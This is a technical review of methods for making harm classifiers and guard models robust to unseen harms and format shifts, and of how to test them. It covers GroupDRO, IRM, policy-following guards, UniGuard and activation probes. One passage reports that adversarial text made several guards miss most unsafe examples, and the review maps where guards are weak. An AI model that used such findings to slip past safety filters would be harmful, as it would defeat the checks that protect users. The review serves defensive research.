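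On the original CelebA images, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with group labels for 988 validation images. GroupDRO reached 88.7% with group labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference is within the variation between runs, so PG-DRO roughly matched GroupDRO with about half a percent of the group labels.

It did much worse on the changed CivilComments data. Shen and colleagues gave each method that needed group labels a 3% sample of the validation comments. Their own method, Bi-PG-DRO, trains the group predictor in the outer problem, so the predictor learns groups that lead to a low worst-group loss on validation comments. A KL penalty keeps the predicted group sizes close to the real ones.

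| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.8% | 91.3% |
| PG-DRO | 16.1% | 82.3% |
| Best earlier method (GIC) | 54.2% | 86.8% |
| Bilevel, fixed $\eta$, no KL penalty | 66.2% | 84.3% |
| Bilevel, fixed $\eta$, KL penalty | 68.0% | 84.7% |
| Bi-PG-DRO, learned $\eta$ | 68.2% | 83.6% |

PG-DRO's 16.1% is less than half of ERM's score. One possible reason is that the groups were predicted badly. Three percent of the validation set is about 1,350 comments, and a random sample of that size would contain around 16 toxic comments about Black people. The researchers then split the sample in two, which left even fewer for training the predictor.

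However, Shen and colleagues found that Bi-PG-DRO's predicted groups could be quite wrong without much harm to validation accuracy, as long as the outer problem kept the worst-group loss low. The method's advantage again seems to come mainly from training on validation data, since learning $\eta$ added only 0.2 points to a version that already scored 68.0%.

Bi-PG-DRO, with few group labels, scored higher in one experiment than the best bilevel method with full group labels did in the other, 68.2% to 59.5% in the worst group and 83.6% to 78.5% on average. More information about groups shouldn't make a classifier worse, so other details of training must have a large effect on these scores.

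ERM also did about as well as GroupDRO, which scored 34.8% in the first experiment. GroupDRO leads ERM by roughly ten points on the standard CivilComments test, but that lead disappeared here once the changed group contained a combination missing from its training examples.

### Looking for cues that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) takes a more direct approach to misleading cues. It trains on several environments, such as different forums, and looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. The practical version minimises

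$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R_e(w\,\Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier's score, $R_e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $w$ scales the score up or down. If the loss in some environment would fall with a different scale, the gradient isn't zero and the classifier pays a penalty.

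Suppose 80% of comments mentioning a certain group are toxic on one forum and 90% on another, and half of all comments on each forum are toxic. The mention should add ln 4 = 1.39 to the log-odds on the first forum and ln 9 = 2.20 on the second. No single weight suits both, so IRM discourages the classifier from using the mention as a cue at all. IRM does not penalise a cue that has the same strength on both forums.

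In 2020, Adragna, Creager and colleagues tested IRM with these percentages on comments from CivilComments in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. They trained simple linear classifiers on ready-made sentence features, then reversed the pattern in the test environment, so that only 10% of comments mentioning the group were toxic.

| Identity mentioned | ERM, training pattern | IRM, training pattern | ERM, reversed pattern | IRM, reversed pattern |
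|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM gained five to ten points on the reversed pattern for three of the four identities and lost three to six on the familiar pattern. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier that ignored the identity cue could reach 80%, so IRM removed only part of the problem. They also chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy on the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shift couldn't do.

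IRM seems to have relied on comment length instead. Adragna and colleagues represented each comment first by the sum of its word vectors and then by their average. The two point in the same direction, but the sum is usually larger for a longer comment. IRM's accuracy on the reversed pattern was 62.3% with sums but fell to 50.0%, the same as guessing, with averages.

The stable cue was therefore probably comment length. Length predicted toxicity equally well in both training environments, which is all that IRM requires, but length doesn't make a comment toxic. The classifier could fail on a platform that limits the length of posts. When the training environments come from the same website, a feature's stability across them is weak evidence that it is causal.

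The experiment also used the same groups in training and testing (toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without the identity) and changed only their proportions. It therefore tested a severe subpopulation shift, which GroupDRO's guarantee covers, rather than an unseen harm.

### Leaving out a whole domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran a tougher test on images. They compared nine algorithms, including ERM, GroupDRO and IRM, on seven datasets. Within each dataset, the same classes appear in several domains, such as different visual styles or photo sources. The researchers trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. GroupDRO treated each training domain as a group.

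In earlier studies, researchers often tuned their own methods more carefully than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. They concluded that well-tuned ERM, with a modern network and random alterations to the training images, performed as well as the specialised methods. On the Office-Home dataset, for example, ERM reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the best published result they found.

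This agrees with the bound, because a domain left out of training corresponds to $d = 1$, where a low worst-group loss guarantees nothing about performance on that domain. GroupDRO could still have performed better in practice if it had learned the right features from the training domains, but it showed no general advantage.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also considered how to choose settings for an unseen domain. One option is to leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. They rejected tuning on the test domain as a valid benchmark and recommended that anyone who does it say so. By that standard, the CivilComments results of Shen and colleagues need a caution, because the validation set appears to include the test variant.

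Later work gives a possible reason why the specialised methods did no better. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that their penalties make the classifier worse at the basic task, which cancels any benefit on new domains. It proposes minimising the penalty only among classifiers that already have the lowest possible training loss, and presents its experiments as support for this explanation. IRM's lower accuracy on the familiar pattern of toxic comments is also consistent with the explanation.

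The more recent gains on CelebA show that a robust method can beat GroupDRO on an unfamiliar variant of one group. These gains involve a small change to a known group rather than a new domain, so they don't overturn the 2020 result.

### No test with a missing harm

Generalising to an unseen domain is still easier than generalising to an unseen harm. In the image study, every test class also appeared in training, so the networks had to recognise a familiar kind of object in a new style. The equivalent for a safety classifier is recognising known harms on a new platform.

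A direct test would remove every example of one harm, such as fraud or hatred of one religious group, from both the training and validation sets. It would then compare ERM with GroupDRO, or plain vote shares with learned annotator weights, on the missing harm. None of the studies of these techniques discussed so far does this. The earlier experiment that removed four risk topics from WildGuardMix comes closest, but it tests a particular guard model and doesn't compare robust with ordinary training. It is therefore still an open question whether GroupDRO or learned soft labels make a classifier better at catching an unseen harm, and we can't settle it from the results on changed groups.

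## How do current guard models cope with unseen harms, and what else helps?

Guard models with standard training can catch some harms that are missing from their labelled data. But they do far worse on some categories than on others, and they can fail almost completely when a familiar harm appears in a new format. The most direct remedy is a guard that takes a written policy as input, because a developer can describe a new harm without collecting examples of it. Such a guard costs more to run, and published tests don't show how well it handles a harm that was absent from its language model's pretraining data.

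### Four missing topics

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports an experiment that removed four risk topics from WildGuardMix. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%, so the guard missed about 38% of the unsafe copyright prompts.

The researchers conclude that the guard learned general signs of unsafe behaviour that carry over from one topic to another. This might also explain the exception, because requests about violence or fraud often mention hurting or deceiving someone, while a request for the full text of a novel looks like many harmless requests.

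This is encouraging evidence for ordinary training, but a guard that flagged every prompt would also catch every missing topic, so the detection rates would be more informative alongside false-alarm rates for harmless prompts on the same four topics. The pretraining data for the guard's underlying language model also very likely covered all four.

### Some harms are much harder than others

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including social media, finance and cybersecurity. They took more than 1,000 rules from published policies and used language models with weak or no safety training to write texts that break each rule. For each text, they then generated a harmless one on the same topic.

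On the Instagram rules, the guards' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Half of the examples are unsafe, so flagging everything would score 0.67 and flagging at random would score 0.50. A score of 0.273 means the guards missed most of the unsafe texts in the identity misrepresentation category. Across all social media rules, the guards caught an average of only 47.9% of unsafe texts.

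A single guard can be just as uneven. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.84 on cybersecurity and 0.05 on rules from the EU's AI Act. Newer versions do handle a wider range of harms. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 on misinformation from 0.045 to 0.692. Progress on common harms was less steady, with the hate speech score peaking at 0.777 in the third version and slipping to 0.734 in the fourth.

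These scores don't measure performance on unseen harms, because Kang and colleagues didn't control which categories each guard had trained on. A low score can mean that the guard was trained on too few examples, or that its policy permits what the benchmark's rule forbids. More data would help in the first case, but in the second the guard needs a different definition of harm.

Guards with good coverage can also fail when the wording changes. The researchers added adversarial text to unsafe examples that the five most advanced guards had all caught. WildGuard then missed 20% of these examples, and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, one of the most accurate guards on unaltered text, missed 93%.

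In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) suggest that classifiers do poorly on some categories because those categories are unclearly defined. They used Llama Guard 3 to sort about 97,000 prompts into seven categories, then trained much smaller models to reproduce its classifications. The table gives F1 scores on 1,176 prompts whose labels came from a separate source.

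| Category | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 student (0.5 billion) | DistilBERT student (66 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
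| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

Models that differ more than a hundredfold in size perform worst on the same three categories. Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this mainly to the definition of harmful advice, which is hard to separate from both harmless advice and illicit acts. If they are right, neither a larger model nor GroupDRO would help much, and the developer would have to redraw the categories.

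The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, however. The student models were trained on Llama Guard's labels, so they would miss the same harms even if the definitions were perfectly clear. Only 76 of the test prompts concern harmful advice. The researchers also converted the test labels from other category lists without checking the result against human judgment. A guard trained independently on human labels would be a better test.

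The three models in the table were better at detecting harmful prompts than at naming the type of harm. On the full benchmark, they flagged 71% to 77% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4% to 10% of harmless ones. When they misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually labelled it safe rather than choosing the wrong harm category, so misclassified threats tend to pass without warning.

Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. However, the new sample is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and 93% of its prompts are harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones.

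### A familiar harm in an unfamiliar format

A request to leak private data might reach a guard as a user's message or as one step in an AI agent's log. *UniGuard* tests whether guards cope with these changes in format. ATBench contains long agent logs, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the input. Each cell below gives the F1 score (out of 100), followed by the expected calibration error in percentage points.

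| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 8.3 / 35.0 | 8.0 / 37.6 | 70.4 / 15.4 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |

Every public guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks. For example, a guard that is 95% confident on average but right only 60% of the time has an error of at least 35 points. Errors this large make confidence scores nearly useless for deciding which cases to send to a human moderator. AgentDoG is badly calibrated even on agent logs, the kind of input it was built for.

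Specialised training helps mainly with the format it targets. PolicyGuard has the highest score on its own benchmark and the lowest on agent logs. A guard can do worse in a different format even when the harms are familiar, so a test that uses only chat prompts can greatly overstate how well it will do inside an agent.

### More examples, real or synthetic

The simplest way to address a gap in coverage is to collect more data. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested this on a small network by adding about 22,000 prompts from four more datasets to the original 75,000. The average F1 over the seven categories rose only from 0.422 to 0.427. F1 on self-harm, the rarest category, rose from 0.573 to 0.645, but the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged also rose, from 16.7% to 19.3%. They ran each version only once, so the small differences may be noise.

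How the loss weighted the categories mattered far more. The researchers multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by

$$a_c = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_c^-}{n_c^+}},\; 12\right)$$

where $n_c^+$ and $n_c^-$ are the numbers of prompts inside and outside category $c$. With 1,300 positive examples among 97,000 prompts, the weight is about 8.6. When they removed these weights, average F1 fell to 0.251 and F1 on self-harm fell to 0.196. False alarms also fell, to 9.0%, because the network flagged less of everything. Like balanced sampling, this fixes the weights in advance.

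Training in these experiments included all seven harms. For a harm with no examples, a developer can ask a language model to write some. The procedure that Kang and colleagues used to build their benchmark would work here because it needs only a written rule. Their harmless counterparts to the harmful examples are also useful, because a guard can't separate the two sets by topic alone.

Synthetic examples let a guard train on imitations of a harm it hasn't seen. But someone must first notice and describe the harm, and the generated examples may not resemble what real users write. They can also introduce a new shortcut. If one language model writes the harmful texts and another writes the harmless ones, the guard can learn to tell the two models apart, much as guards learned to treat refusals as harmless. Kang and colleagues used their examples to test guards, so their results don't show whether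 training on such examples would help with real cases of a new harm.

### Labels that the model reads

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class, so adding a class means adding an output and retraining. *GLiGuard* avoids the extra output by placing the names of the labels in the input, next to the text. The network processes labels and text together and produces a vector $h_c$ for each label $c$. A small scoring network $\psi$, the same for all labels, turns the vector into a probability:

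$$p_c = \sigma\big(\psi(h_c)\big)$$

This formula applies to harm categories, since one text can belong to several. During training, the order of the labels changes at every step and each label has a 15% chance of being left out, so the model learns to work with incomplete lists.

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, yet its average F1 on harmful prompts is 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It takes 26 milliseconds to process a short text on a data-centre GPU, while Qwen3Guard-8B takes 426.

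A developer could add a fifteenth harm to the list without changing the network, but the model's score for it might mean little. Training used the same 14 harm categories throughout, so the model could learn what each name stands for without learning to interpret a new one. The researchers leave other label lists to future work, so their benchmarks provide no evidence about harms missing from training.

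Guard models are known to raise false alarms. GLiGuard flagged the question "Like a gun?" as violence. On XSTest, which includes many harmless cases that sound harmful, its F1 was 74.3, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard. Some apparent false alarms come from doubtful benchmark labels, though, such as one that marks a request to find a hit man as safe. The share of annotators who chose each label would help to separate such cases from clear mistakes.

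### Policies that the model reads

A policy-following guard takes a written policy as input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts it with guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which have built-in definitions of what is unsafe. The developer of a dating site could write a paragraph about a new romance scam, with examples of what is and isn't allowed, and the guard would apply it to the next message. The developer can also edit the policy if the definition of harm changes.

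The open gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, reason in writing before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for emerging harms, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than quality. These are the developer's own observations, not the results of a controlled test on new harms.

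OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which the gpt-oss-safeguard models applied several policies to each text at once and did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the trusted labels for every policy. This is demanding, since a guard that is right 95% of the time on each of five policies would score only 77% if its errors were independent. But the score combines misses and false alarms, and it doesn't show whether the policies covered harms that were new to the models.

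TechInformed, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still outperform these models on some complex risks, and that these models can be too slow and compute-intensive to check every message. Soft labels and GroupDRO remain relevant for those classifiers.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) has since added ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, which developers can use with these models. Others have released newer guards of this kind, such as IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which judges text against criteria that the developer supplies. *RePolicy* (2026) includes that model. *CourtGuard* (2026) also aims to adapt to new policies without retraining, and uses the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model as a baseline.

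The scores in *UniGuard* suggest that learning to follow one kind of policy carries over only partly to another. PolicyGuard's F1 was 87.6 on its own benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, but 72.0 on DynaBench, barely above the 70.4 of Qwen3Guard-4B, which was not trained specifically to follow policies. DynaGuard scored 75.5 on DynaBench and 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 76.9 and 81.8 on the same two benchmarks, so broad ability may matter as much as specialised training.

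*PolicyMem* (2026) tests guards on taxonomies, or lists of harm categories, held out from training. This is useful evidence about how guards handle new definitions, but a held-out taxonomy can include harms already seen in training under different names. Violence and hate speech, for instance, appear in most taxonomies.

Reasoning before the verdict could help a guard with an unfamiliar harm, because it can compare the text with the policy clause by clause instead of relying on the text's resemblance to past examples. *AdaGuard* (2026) is one such guard. Performance can still be uneven, though. In PolicyMem's comparison, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning guard from Nvidia had an F1 of 0.94 for unsafe responses on one benchmark and 0.72 on another. To isolate the benefit of reasoning, researchers would have to test the same guard with and without it on a harm missing from the guard's training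 data.

Most of the extra time goes into generating the output text. In GLiGuard's speed tests, ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took 85 milliseconds on a short text because it writes only "yes" or "no". Qwen3Guard has only 4 billion parameters but took 421 milliseconds because it writes a short structured verdict. A guard that first writes a paragraph of reasoning takes even longer.

### Training on one case in several formats

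The UniGuard model is an attempt to fix the format problem. Its developers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs. They then trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on these three formats and the original prompts and responses.

Besides cross-entropy, training uses a contrastive loss that pulls together the network's representations of the same case. For one version $i$ of a case, the loss is

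$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is its representation, $P_i$ contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, the lower sum covers all the other texts in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Suppose the scaled similarity is 2 to another version of the case, and 2 and 0 to two unrelated texts. The fraction is 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. If training changes the similarities to 4, 0 and 0, the loss falls to 0.04.

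This loss also pushes apart two different unsafe cases, so the network learns to recognise the same case in several formats rather than to find what different harms have in common.

A third loss improves calibration. Let $c$ be the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, and $r$ the average probability that it gives to the correct label on the other versions. Leaving out small tolerances, the loss is

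$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r)^2+\lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c)^2$$

with a larger penalty for overconfidence. If the guard is 95% confident about a prompt but gives the correct label only 60% on the other versions, the loss is $0.35^2$, or 0.12, times $\lambda_{\text{over}}$. A confident mistake on one version escapes this penalty if the guard is confidently right on the others, so cross-entropy has to correct it.

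| UniGuard training | Average F1 on the three benchmarks | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Five formats, cross-entropy only | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Five formats, all three losses | 68.7 | 7.9 |

About 70% of the gain in F1 comes from ordinary training on the new formats. The special losses account for the rest and for most of the improvement in calibration. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar cyberbullying comments but left an average error of 18.5 points here, evidently because a temperature chosen on one set of formats doesn't suit every other.

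UniGuard's F1 on ordinary prompts and responses also fell by only 0.35 points on average. But the agent logs were unfamiliar only in their layout, because training included synthetic agent logs. The harms came from the same broad public collections as many guards' training data, and the researchers don't claim robustness to entirely new safety domains. Like hierarchical DRO, the method addresses a shift within groups, but it prepares for realistic format changes.

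### Reading a model's activations

A chatbot's language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. A small classifier can use these activations to judge whether the prompt is harmful. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) left Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and trained a six-layer network on the 4,096 activations from its final layer at the prompt's last token.

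The classifier's F1 was 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0. WildGuard, which has about 7 billion parameters, scored 81.9 on Aegis 2.0. The classifier runs in under a millisecond, while the chatbot typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its reply.

Khatri and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on separate parts of the same datasets, so the tests included no type of harm that was absent from training. This also gives the classifier an advantage over guards trained on other data. On WildJailbreak, they used only plain harmful and harmless prompts and left out the adversarial ones, so the score of 99.1 is little evidence of how well the classifier handles disguised requests.

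*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) comes closer to testing on unfamiliar data. Its Latent Guard also uses activations, but was trained on a much smaller and narrower set of examples than Llama Guard 3. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the version built on Qwen2 scored 80.1, compared with 92.6 for Llama Guard 3. The signal partly carried over to data from another source, but not well enough to replace a broadly trained guard. The researchers suggest that choosing examples to cover more kinds of harm might help.

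*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some reason to expect activations to carry over between harms. It argues that different kinds of harmful response depend on one shared mechanism. The researchers used requests about one category of harm to decide which parts of a model to remove, then tested the reduced model on another category. They checked by hand that neither set contained examples from the other category. But a shared mechanism for producing harmful text doesn't guarantee a shared signal for detecting it, and the model's pretraining data had still included many kinds of harm.

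Activation classifiers also require access to the chatbot's internals, which a company using another firm's model through an online service usually doesn't have. Different models compute different activations, so a developer who switches models will probably have to train a new classifier.

### What each approach costs

The main work in using GroupDRO and soft labels is labelling. The alternatives shift more of the work to writing policies, generating data or running a larger model.

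| Approach | What a new harm requires | Cost in use | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Labelled examples in groups | No increase | Average accuracy fell by 2.2 points on CivilComments |
| Soft labels | Several votes on each example | No increase | Depends on the new threshold |
| Broader or synthetic data | More examples, or a rule for generating them | No increase | Rose from 16.7% to 19.3% with more real data |
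| Label list (GLiGuard) | A label name, though new names are untested | 26 ms for a short text on a GPU | Trigger words cause some |
| Written policy with reasoning | A clear definition | A large model writes its reasoning | OpenAI's main test doesn't separate them |
| Several formats (UniGuard) | Examples that a model can rewrite | One 0.6-billion-parameter guard | F1 combines them with misses |
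| Activation classifier | Labelled examples and access to activations | Under 1 ms | Up to 16% of flagged texts were safe |

The false-alarm figures come from different datasets and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. A developer's choice depends more on what data is missing. If examples exist but one group is small, GroupDRO or balanced sampling takes little extra effort. If nobody has collected examples but somebody can define the harm, a written policy is the natural place to start.

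### Combining the methods

Many of these methods could work together because they change different parts of the system. UniGuard's five formats would make natural groups for GroupDRO, which could give more weight to whichever format currently has the highest loss. An activation classifier is even easier to adapt because, like last-layer retraining, it works on fixed features. A developer could therefore try soft labels, GroupDRO and learned annotator weights without retraining the language model.

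Soft labels would also suit distillation. Cruz Filho and colleagues recorded Llama Guard's classifications as hard labels, which discards any uncertainty in its predictions. Training the student models on Llama Guard's probabilities would preserve it.

A policy-following guard could serve as an extra annotator in Cheng and colleagues' method, which learns how far to trust the labels from three language models. The developer could write a policy for the new harm, have the guard label a large sample of real messages, and train a small, fast classifier on those labels. But the method would still need some clean examples of the new harm to learn when to trust the guard on it.

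UniGuard's developers added training data with explicit policies, which mainly improved the score on PolicyGuardBench. Cruz Filho and colleagues combined distillation with class weights. UniGuard, GLiGuard, the distilled students and Khatri and colleagues' classifier all learned from hard labels without GroupDRO, so their results don't show what soft labels or GroupDRO would add.

Developers could also use two guards in sequence. A lightweight classifier would check every text and pass the uncertain ones to a policy-following guard, which would keep the average compute per text low. How well this works depends on calibration. In a test where UniGuard could defer cases when its confidence was low, it classified 73% to 78% of all cases itself. When trained without the calibration loss, it classified only 34% to 42%, although it was more accurate on those.

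The first classifier is the weak point for unseen harms, because the second guard never checks text that the first confidently labels safe, however well the policy describes the harm. Sending the second guard a random sample of these texts would reveal some of the misses, but finding a rare harm would take a large sample.

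## How should a classifier be tested for harms it has not seen?

The most direct test is to remove every example of one kind of harm before training, then measure how much of that harm the classifier catches while flagging only a small, fixed share of harmless text. Researchers can credit a good result to soft labels, GroupDRO or learned annotator weights only if they also compare it with simpler methods given the same data and tuning. The main pitfalls are leaks between training and test data, and small groups whose scores vary by chance.

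### The test in order

1. Choose the shift: a new mix of known harms, new wording, a new platform or an unseen harm.
2. For an unseen harm, remove the whole category from the training set, the clean set, the validation set and the texts used to set the threshold.
3. Remove training texts that nearly duplicate test texts.
4. Train and tune every method, and fix its threshold, without the category.
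5. Put the category back, withhold another, and repeat until every category has had its turn.
6. Run the final test once.

The first step matters because tests described in similar terms can hold out different things. *Shieldstral* (2026) tests a guard on 90 categories written independently of its training categories, but the two lists cover similar harms, so it tests new definitions rather than new harms. *ProGuard* removes half of the categories from the model's list, but the model may still have trained on those harms.

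Withholding a dataset is easier than withholding a category. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets. He measured AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when he withheld each dataset from training in turn.

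Two of the datasets contain direct harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin withheld one at a time from training and 44.6% when he withheld both. The same change lowered accuracy on jailbreaks by only one point. Even the 44.6% doesn't measure accuracy on an unseen harm, because the categories are types of attack rather than harm. A request about weapons can appear in training as a jailbreak and in the test as a plain question.

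Removing a category from training takes care when one text can belong to several. A message may be both a scam and a threat, so deleting only the texts whose main label is "fraud" leaves some fraud in training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes a stricter procedure, in which a language model listed every category that applied to each text. The researchers dropped all texts with the withheld category and checked the rest by hand. They ran an experiment only if at least 50 texts remained.

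Researchers also have to decide whether to keep harmless texts on the same topic in the training data. If they remove harmful texts about fraud but keep harmless questions about banks and passwords, the classifier can learn that the topic is safe, because every training text on it is harmless. If they remove both, the topic is new to the classifier. Either situation can occur in practice, so it makes sense to test both and report the results separately.

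### Near-duplicates and repeated rows

A test prompt may have a close copy in the training data even when the two come from datasets with different names. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* checks for this with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two prompts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Two prompts with ten distinct words each, eight of them shared, have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. After removing common words such as "the", the researchers found that 10.2% of the test prompts in Aegis 2.0 had a similarity of at least 0.9 to a prompt in WildGuardMix's training set.

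Word overlap doesn't detect paraphrases, so researchers should also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Such duplicates can make the false-alarm rate look too low.

Repeated rows can also distort measured accuracy. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), a guard for AI agents had an accuracy of 84.8% over 731 rows of agent logs. The rows came from 197 interactions, and when each interaction counted once, accuracy fell to 71.6%. All rows from one interaction belong on the same side of the split, and the sample size for any confidence interval is closer to 197 than to 731.

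### Rotation and the final test

Testing a classifier on a single withheld category can mislead, because the result can depend heavily on which category is chosen. When four topics were withheld from the lightweight guardrail, its F1 score rose from 98.7 to 100.0 for violence, stayed at 98.9 for misinformation, and fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright. A test on violence alone would have suggested that withholding a harm does not reduce the guardrail's performance on it.

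If researchers see the results of a rotation, adjust their method and rotate again, the withheld categories become validation data. One solution is to rotate through 10 of 14 categories during development and leave the other 4 untouched until the end.

When fraud is withheld for the test, researchers can choose the method's settings by leaving out each of the other harms in turn, much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did with image domains. This uses category labels, so the method no longer counts as working without group labels.

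### How different is the test text?

A two-sample test measures how easily a classifier can tell training text from test text. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used one to check whether their test prompts were really unfamiliar. They were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the procedure works equally well for a safety classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of training and test prompts and convert each to an embedding.
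2. Train a logistic regression on four fifths of the prompts to predict which set each came from.
3. Compute the AUC on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has served as the test.
4. Do the same with two random halves of the training data for reference.

An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Kumar and colleagues found an AUC of 0.503 for the two halves of their training data. For the three test sets, the values were 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. A different embedding model gave nearly the same values.

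These values show that the prompts differ, but not that the harms are new. Every harm category in the test also appeared in training, though many appeared there only rarely. Malware and cyberattacks, for instance, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The logistic regression may also have relied on style. Fomin could predict a prompt's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same activations that his malicious-prompt classifier used.

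A high AUC for distinguishing a test set from the training data doesn't mean that the test is hard. AdvBench was the easiest set to distinguish, yet after standard training two of the three chatbots gave fewer harmful answers on it than on the other two sets.

Running the test separately on harmful and harmless texts would be more informative. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 between withheld fraud texts and the harmful training texts, but 0.52 between harmless test texts and harmless training texts. The difference then probably comes from the harm, because the sources look alike. If both values are 0.95, the test set may differ mainly in format or origin. Repeating the comparison for each category shows which harms are furthest from the rest.

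### Comparing one ingredient at a time

Seven methods are enough to separate the effects of soft labels, GroupDRO and learned annotator weights.

| Method | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on majority votes | – | The baseline |
| Label smoothing | ERM on majority votes | Any softening of the labels |
| Soft labels | Label smoothing | The annotators' actual disagreement |
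| Balanced sampling | Soft labels | Fixed extra weight for small groups |
| GroupDRO | Balanced sampling | Weights that follow the losses |
| Learned weights, average outer loss | Soft labels | Learning which annotators to trust |
| Learned weights, GroupDRO outer loss | Learned weights, average outer loss | Focusing on the worst clean group |

The balanced-sampling and GroupDRO classifiers should train on soft labels here, so that they differ from the soft-label row only in how they weight the texts. Cheng and colleagues' study does not include the row with an average outer loss.

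Including a balanced-sampling baseline can change the conclusion. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, balanced sampling and GroupDRO, and balanced sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On both datasets, it achieved more than 85% of GroupDRO's gain over ERM, which a reader who saw only ERM and GroupDRO would attribute entirely to GroupDRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, balanced sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

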